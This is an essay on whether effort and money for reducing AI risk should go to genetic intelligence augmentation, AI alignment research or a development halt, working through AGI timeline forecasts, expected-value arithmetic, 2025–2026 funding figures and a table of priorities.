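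Forecasts on the website Metaculus are much earlier. As of February 2026, its users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The median had been fifty years away as recently as 2020, though both dates moved two years later in the year before February 2026. To count as AGI in this forecast, a system must meet four conditions, which include passing a long conversation test and assembling a model car. 80,000 Hours thinks this is not a good definition. A system could meet all four and still be unable to run a company or a research programme.

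People who run AI companies tend to give early dates too. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, though he allowed that it might take much longer. In 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of AGI in five to ten years, and Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a company's target for one occupation. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks predictions by Amodei, Hassabis and others for the full automation of most mental work, which is a different event again. These executives know about unreleased models, but they also have a reason to make predictions that impress investors.

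The deadline for augmentation is the day somebody builds an unaligned system that nobody can stop, and none of these events marks that day exactly. Such a system might be hopeless at some professions or far too expensive to sell, so it could arrive well before the panel's AGI. It could also arrive some years after AI matches people at most work. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* expects that models of about 2031 will be able to build their successors without human help, but slowly, because they would learn each new skill only by training another model. That process might take many years to become explosive.

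### The halt that augmentation needs

Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt to come first. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They say this would fail even if doctors, with help from today's kind of AI, soon augmented adults well beyond Einstein's level, because a race would leave those adults too little time. They do think AI made specifically for biotechnology might speed up augmentation research. It might cut ten years of development to five, but augmented children would still need twenty years to grow up.

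Most proposals to slow AI would delay it far too briefly for augmentation to matter. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That is enough time to test a model, but it would take more than a hundred 90-day waits in a row to reach 2053, when a child born in 2033 would be 20. The AI Futures Project's proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040, when that child would be seven.

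Only a halt like the one MIRI wants would be long enough, and it would have to last about 26 years for the first augmented researchers to start work and 46 for them to finish. International restrictions have lasted that long before, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and still binds most of the world. But North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb, and India and Pakistan never joined and built their own. The world has survived those failures, but it might not survive even one failure of a halt on superintelligence.

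### Are confident short forecasts justified?

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* concedes that genetic augmentation is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. On the fastest schedule in the table, the oldest augmented children would be nine at the end of that period. But he thinks no one should be more than about 80% sure that AGI will arrive that soon.

He thinks AI's rapid progress has a less alarming explanation. Companies trained their models on an enormous amount of human writing, and the models are good at roughly the things people have demonstrated in it. They still need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, and they are worse at inventing useful concepts. They may therefore have copied the results of human intelligence without gaining much of the ability that produced them. If so, their progress doesn't show that researchers already have most of the ideas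 they need for AGI. He also doubts that AI's help with programming will bring AGI much closer, since he thinks the most important research was never short of programmers.

The first part of this argument has become harder to defend. Models have proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, so they can't have copied those proofs. A commenter on the *FAQ* explained that developers can teach a model skills nobody has demonstrated by setting it problems they don't know how to solve and rewarding correct answers. Benson-Tilsen replied to another reader that he had never been sceptical about theorem proving. That is fair, but his argument then depends on work that can't be checked automatically, such as choosing which questions are worth asking.

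However, he only needs there to be a meaningful chance that AGI comes after 2042. Someone who thinks AGI is likely by then can still leave a 20% or 30% chance that it comes later. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put that chance much higher, since their figures imply only about a one in four chance of AGI by 2042. The Metaculus figures suggest that AGI by then is more likely than not, but not nearly certain.

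Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes genetic engineering for future children. Undark (2026) described its gathering in Berkeley. The project's supporters have to accept the same uncertainty. A reader of *a basic case for donating to the berkeley genomics project* asked whether its case meant not believing that AGI would arrive within two decades. The reply was that it meant not being very confident that AGI would arrive by then.

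### What an early start is worth

His other reply is that starting sooner helps if AGI comes late. The *FAQ* gives a simple example. Suppose that each year has a 5% chance of bringing AGI, if it hasn't come already, and that AGI is fatal unless augmented people have first made the world safe. An early start lets them finish in 40 years, and a late start in 50. In a hundred possible futures:

- AGI comes within 40 years in about 87, and augmentation is too late either way.
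- AGI comes between years 40 and 50 in about five, and the early start saves everyone.
- AGI comes after year 50 in about eight, and either start is soon enough.

An early start therefore helps only if AGI arrives between the two finishing dates. Five futures in a hundred is still a large share when the alternative is extinction, but that share falls to about one in a hundred if the yearly chance of AGI is 10%.

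The calculation in *The benefit of intervening sooner* is more detailed and gives somewhat smaller gains, mostly because it compares shorter delays. It again uses a 5% yearly chance of AGI, but varies how long the research takes. Having the technique in five years instead of ten reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points. Even if the technique arrives in five years, augmented people finish the research before AGI only about 10% of the time. That falls to about 8% if the technique takes ten years, and about 1% if it takes fifty, as a sceptic might expect.

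Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that his assumptions are generous. In his model, AGI is certain to be fatal without the plan, and augmented people are certain to succeed if they have long enough. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance each that the technique works, that the people it produces can make AGI safe, and that AGI would have been catastrophic without them. The five points from the *FAQ* example shrink to about 0.6. If extra effort brings the finishing date forward by one year rather than ten, less than a tenth of a point remains. That would still save more than six million lives on average, counting only people now alive. The model also assumes that augmentation doesn't affect when AGI arrives, but bringing AGI forward by only a year or two could wipe out a gain this small.

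The odds change a good deal under the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Spreading their probabilities evenly between the dates they gave leaves about a 35% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2073. Finishing in 2073 rather than 2083 would then raise the chance of finishing before AGI by nearly six percentage points, before any discounts.

Benson-Tilsen adds that people should put effort where it can change the outcome. If AGI is five years away and alignment is as hard as he believes, hardly anything will help, so futures in which AGI arrives later deserve more attention than their probability alone would suggest. He compares solving alignment in 15 years to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the moon in that time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also questions whether people should focus on the earliest dates, and compares futures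 in which AI fully automates its own research by 2027 with others in which that takes until 2045. But even the later date is too early for the genetic route, because a child born in 2033 would be twelve in 2045.

His argument also leaves out the effect a halt could have. If governments can stop AI development at all, stopping it matters most in the futures where AGI would otherwise arrive early, and in those futures governments would have to act before any augmented person could help.

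### A way out of the halt, or a reason to break it

Benson-Tilsen agrees that a halt is a top priority, but asks what people would do with it. He likens a halt with no plan for ending it to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. Officials can enforce a halt for years, but new ways around it will appear as computers get cheaper and theorists have new ideas. Augmented people might fix the underlying problem by solving alignment, designing a ban that is harder to evade, or finding some other way to make the world safe.

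The earlier arithmetic can show how much the two plans depend on each other. Suppose a halt reduces the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 2%. If augmented people need 40 years, their chance of finishing before AGI arrives rises from about 13% to 45%. Starting ten years early now adds about eight percentage points to that chance instead of five. A perfect halt would remove the need to hurry, since AGI could not arrive while the children grew up. An early start therefore helps most when the halt is fairly good but likely to fail eventually, which is probably the best kind anyone could get.

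According to the *FAQ*, if there is only one long-term way out, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. That holds if the halt has a fixed end. But a longer halt would also help ordinary alignment researchers, diplomats and anyone who comes up with a new plan. If the two were equally hard to achieve, the longer halt would be better unless augmentation is the only way out.

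Augmentation could also weaken the agreement it depends on. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that governments might pursue AGI more urgently if a rival were developing augmentation and not sharing it. If the United States and China agreed to a halt, China might then learn that thousands of highly augmented American children would reach adulthood in the 2050s. Americans might say the children would work on alignment, but nobody could promise that, and the children could just as well design weapons or run a better economy. China would have about twenty years to respond. It could start a similar programme or demand a share in the American one, but it might decide that only a secret AGI project would keep it from falling behind permanently.

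The long childhood at least gives both countries time to negotiate. They could publish the technique, let each other's citizens use it, and have the resulting researchers work in a joint institute. Such a deal would be easiest to reach before the first births, when neither country has an advantage to give up.

Voters might be harder to reassure than governments. Benson-Tilsen estimates that about 70% of the public opposes using genetic technology to increase intelligence. If the stated purpose of a halt were to raise a generation of geniuses, many people who would otherwise support stopping AI could turn against it. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to argue about augmentation only after the halt avoids this problem, but each year the development work waits for that argument delays every date in the table by a year.

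## How should effort and money be divided?

Donors and people choosing careers have to ask what one more dollar or researcher would add to the work others are already doing. A donor who believes that making people smarter is the better plan can still be right to give the next thousand dollars to alignment, or the other way round. Similarly, a town needs clean water more than books, but if it has a good waterworks and no library, a small grant may do more for a library.

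Benson-Tilsen applies the same reasoning even within augmentation. If only five people worked full time on strong augmentation, he would not move any of them to methods that promise small gains. If fifteen people already worked on it, a sixteenth might reasonably try those methods.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. They often compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that solving a problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem people would solve if they put in, say, 1% more effort. Neglectedness is how much a fixed sum would enlarge the present effort. A million dollars doubles the effort in a field that spends a million, but adds only 0.1% in a field that spends a billion. Multiplying the three gives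 the value of an extra dollar:

good per extra dollar = good per share of the problem solved × share solved per 1% more effort × percentage of extra effort per dollar

Neglected fields tend to have better opportunities left, because the first people to enter a field usually take the most promising projects. But a field may be neglected because experts looked at it and saw no way to make progress.

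For preventing an AI catastrophe, alignment is somewhat more important, because augmented people would still have to succeed in removing the danger. But Benson-Tilsen would consider augmentation a very good cause even if AI posed no risk, partly because the same genetic methods could prevent disease.

People disagree more about tractability. Benson-Tilsen worked on alignment for about a decade, much of it at MIRI, and concluded that extra resources currently make basically no difference there. He thinks research in several areas of reproductive biology would progress much faster with more money. However, he is not a trained biologist, and he is not fully satisfied with the checks he paid experts to do on parts of his reasoning.

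### What people spend now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough. They count some money twice, because funders give to each other, and they cover policy and computer security as well as alignment. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is allocating to catastrophic risks of all kinds. But the totals leave out what AI companies spend on aligning their own models.

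About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. There doesn't seem to be a similar count of people working on augmentation to reduce the risk from AI, but a few dozen is probably a generous guess.

The clearest figure for augmentation funding comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which opened a round on human self-enhancement and empowerment in 2026. It planned to distribute $2 to $4 million from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. That is 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the AI safety total.

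The fund invited charities and companies to propose technical research on self-enhancement, or philosophical research on how people should use it. It gave eyeglasses and antibiotics as past examples. Its main reason was that enhancement, especially of intelligence, offers "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". Yudkowsky and Soares think biological humans can't keep pace, and want smarter people to work on alignment instead. An implant that made office workers more productive might therefore suit the fund's aim but do nothing for alignment. Benson-Tilsen, one of several people recommending grants in the round, was mainly looking for projects that tackle the obstacles to strong augmentation.

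Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November. It had published none when Manifund last updated its bulletin. The final sum could exceed the plan, since the fund recommended $63 million in its main round after estimating $14 to $28 million. But nearly half of the $63 million came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and the fund named only Tallinn as a donor for the self-enhancement round. Even ten times the planned sum would be 1% or 2% of the AI safety total.

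Augmentation looks less neglected if one counts commercial work. Merge Labs alone raised about $250 million for brain interfaces. But investors mostly fund products that patients or parents will buy, and those products may not need the hardest steps. For example, a company can sell embryo selection for years without learning how to put the right chemical marks on the DNA of a laboratory-made egg.

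### What would a year cost?

A neglected field deserves money only if the money produces progress. On fairly sceptical assumptions, the earlier arithmetic suggested that having augmented people finish their work one year sooner would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. Suppose that another $570 million for AI safety would lower the risk by one point, a figure invented for illustration. At that rate, a reduction of 0.06 points through AI safety spending would cost about $34 million, so augmentation is the better buy if the same amount can bring the finishing date forward by more than a year. If extra money for AI safety achieves only a tenth as much, augmentation is the better buy at up to about $340 million per year gained.

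Nobody knows how much money it would take to bring human intelligence augmentation a year closer. A small grant to a laboratory stuck on a key problem might save several years, while a large programme might only fund work that other scientists were about to do anyway. A donor could find out for comparatively little money by paying a panel of stem cell biologists and geneticists, including some who dislike the idea of augmentation, to say which steps are holding the field back and how much sooner they could finish them with more funding.

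An influx of money may also change the price of progress in alignment. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, suggests that the field may be heading for a "funding shock", and cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 to $100 billion a year in potential philanthropic spending. Most of that would go to other causes, but 2% of the lower figure is $740 million, more than total AI safety funding for 2025. The money has been slow to arrive so far. According to the July edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation was the only big funder that had not been in the field for a long time.

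If the money does come, it could arrive faster than people who know how to use it, since a good alignment researcher takes years to train. An extra dollar for alignment would then buy less than it does today. Biology already has thousands of trained researchers and equipped laboratories, so researchers working on augmentation might use some of the money sooner.

### The proposal to effective altruists

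In March 2026 Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, asked effective altruists to make human intelligence amplification a cause area, meaning a field that the movement funds and studies over many years. He wrote that if the movement had already decided against this, it should say so publicly. When a reader questioned whether amplification should be a top priority, he agreed that it should not become one immediately. For now he wanted some effective altruists to investigate whether it deserved much more investment.

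When the same reader asked about funding, Benson-Tilsen answered that an extra dollar is much better spent on augmentation, or on supporting a global ban on AGI research, than on more alignment research, though he acknowledged that this was controversial. His decade in the field gives the opinion some weight. But the recent experiments in which AI agents reduced known faults in small models suggest that money can still buy progress on the easier parts of alignment. His claim is more plausible for the parts that nobody can yet measure.

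Benson-Tilsen argued that augmentation would show people they need not risk everything on AGI. A commenter, David T, replied that companies are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and better at solving problems than the smartest people, and to arrive much sooner. In David T's view, no one is building it out of fear of a shortage of clever humans.

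This is probably right about the companies, but Benson-Tilsen's answer concerns everybody else. If governments seriously considered a global ban, people would object that AI might cure cancer, and he wants to be able to tell them they can have such cures without the danger. That would help, but he would be asking patients to wait. Augmented children would not start work until the 2050s, too late for someone who has cancer in 2030.

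Another commenter proposed a much cheaper way to raise intelligence. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works to get lead out of paint, can reportedly raise IQ for less than a dollar per point. At a dollar per point, $3 million would give three million children one extra point each. If their average IQ were 100, the number above 145 would rise from about 4,050 to about 5,030. That is a large return for the money, even though the increase would be smaller if their average were lower and few of these people might ever hear of alignment.

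Benson-Tilsen called the charity's work fantastic, if the figure is right, but pointed out that the gains from removing lead can't be repeated once it is gone. He also thinks humanity most needs more extremely intelligent people, and removing lead would almost never produce anyone with an IQ of 205. The commenter suspected that the world has a greater shortage of people who can put existing ideas into practice, which would make average intelligence more important. A donor who wants to advance alignment should take the lead charity seriously if they think the field needs more people like its current researchers, but should not expect lead removal to help if they think it needs people more intelligent than anyone now living.

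Some readers thought the movement should not discuss the subject at all. One argued that repeatedly discussing anything like eugenics damages the movement's reputation in global health and drives away people from groups that suffered under eugenics. Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposes eugenic policies, such as paying certain kinds of people to have children or not to have them, and wants to hear from anyone the subject puts off. If the critic is right, some of the harm from augmentation work falls on charities unrelated to it. A donor outside the movement could fund the same work with less of this harm.

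Benson-Tilsen works on augmentation because he hopes it will reduce the risk from AI, but he wants parents to use it for their own children's benefit and opposes pressuring them by appealing to any supposed benefit to humanity. This is a sensible protection against coercion, but it gives donors less control over the result. Donors who fund an alignment laboratory are paying for alignment research, while those who fund augmentation may eventually help produce brilliant people who take no interest in AI.

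### How four beliefs change the answer

Much of the disagreement about priorities comes from different answers to four questions: whether present researchers could align a superintelligence, whether AGI will arrive within about fifteen years if nobody stops it, whether governments could keep a halt going for decades, and whether augmentation would help alignment more than it would help capabilities research. The table gives a rough priority for each combination of answers.

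| Could present researchers solve alignment? | AGI within 15 years? | Long halt achievable? | Priority if augmentation helps alignment more | Priority if it helps capabilities more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Alignment research | Alignment research |
| Yes | No | Either | Alignment research, with some augmentation as insurance | Alignment research |
| No | Yes | Yes | A halt, with augmentation research starting now | A halt, with augmentation only once it is secure |
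| No | Yes | No | Long shots, such as automated alignment research | The same long shots |
| No | No | Yes | Augmentation and a halt together | A halt, with augmentation only once it is secure |
| No | No | No | Augmentation | Better institutions and alignment theory |

AI companies act as if the first row were true. Yudkowsky and Soares are closest to the third row, although they would postpone the argument about augmentation until after the halt. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that present researchers can succeed, but he considers it more likely than most people do that AGI is decades away.

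Few people should be certain about all four beliefs, and a donor who is 70% confident in one row need not give it 70% of the money. Somebody with $10,000 barely changes either field, and would do best to give everything to whichever looks better at present. A foundation with a billion dollars can pay for all the best augmentation projects and have only worse ones left, so it should stop funding augmentation when another dollar would do as much good in alignment.

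For a large foundation that thinks augmentation helps alignment more than capabilities research, the right amount is therefore probably small but above zero, because the field has so little money now. But if augmentation mainly speeds up capabilities research, extra money does harm, and a million dollars does more harm in a tiny field than in a large one. Funders need to judge which effect is larger before they treat the lack of other funding as a reason to give.

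### Do the two efforts need the same people?

The projects that interest Benson-Tilsen require people who know about chromosomes, cell culture, the chemical marks on DNA, and how to handle tiny amounts of fluid. Few such people would otherwise work on alignment, so hiring them takes almost nothing away from it. A scientist who can turn stem cells into early eggs would need years of retraining to study what happens inside a language model, and few machine learning researchers could run an embryo laboratory.

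Yudkowsky and Soares are an example of this division. On the If Anyone Builds It page that invites people to work on augmentation, they say they are not experts in the relevant biotechnology, but they offer to put funders, scientists and policymakers in touch with one another. This takes far less of their time than doing the research would.

The two efforts do compete for people with more general skills. A philosopher, a statistician or someone who knows how to found an organisation could work on either. Benson-Tilsen, an experienced alignment researcher, left that field to work on augmentation. The same few policy specialists might advise a government on an AI treaty or on the rules for laboratory-made eggs.

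Money is easier to move between the two fields than people are. Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, and its fifteen confirmed evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen. Augmentation projects that apply there would compete directly with alignment projects, but some of the evaluators would be sympathetic to both.

Public goodwill may be the hardest thing to share, since many voters who might support a halt dislike genetic enhancement of intelligence. Separate organisations with their own donors and spokespeople would reduce this problem, if they were open about any links between them.

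### Work that could help both

Wei Dai recommends slowing AI partly because it gives people more time both to study alignment and to become more intelligent. Short delays would mostly help alignment research, because augmented children would still be growing up when they ended, but a halt lasting decades could help both a great deal.

Some of the groundwork for a halt is already attracting more money than augmentation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another for security risks. The inspections would give people practice at checking what happens inside a rival's laboratory, which any serious agreement to halt would need, though they are not meant to enforce a halt themselves.

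Wei Dai's hope of making AI better at philosophy is another example. Others want AI tools that help groups reason together. Such a tool might trace a claim to its evidence, record whose forecasts came true, or help two governments find terms both would accept. Groups could start using these tools within a few years, and they would be useful whether the next task was to judge an alignment method or to write a law on embryo editing.

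These tools could backfire. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists*, a forum post about such projects, warns that better coordination also makes collusion easier, so software that helps governments agree on a treaty might help companies form a cartel. A group with better foresight than others could turn that advantage into money and influence, then use those to get further ahead. The post suggests releasing tools in ways that limit misuse. For example, a program that checks the evidence for public claims could be free to everyone, while one that plans strategy for a single organisation would need more caution.

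Researchers could test these tools much sooner than augmented people. They could give a reasoning tool to half of the panels that review alignment proposals, include some proposals with known flaws, and count how many of those each panel caught. If the tool helped, donors could improve judgement without waiting for a generation to grow up. If it did not, they would have lost a few months and could put the money into something else.
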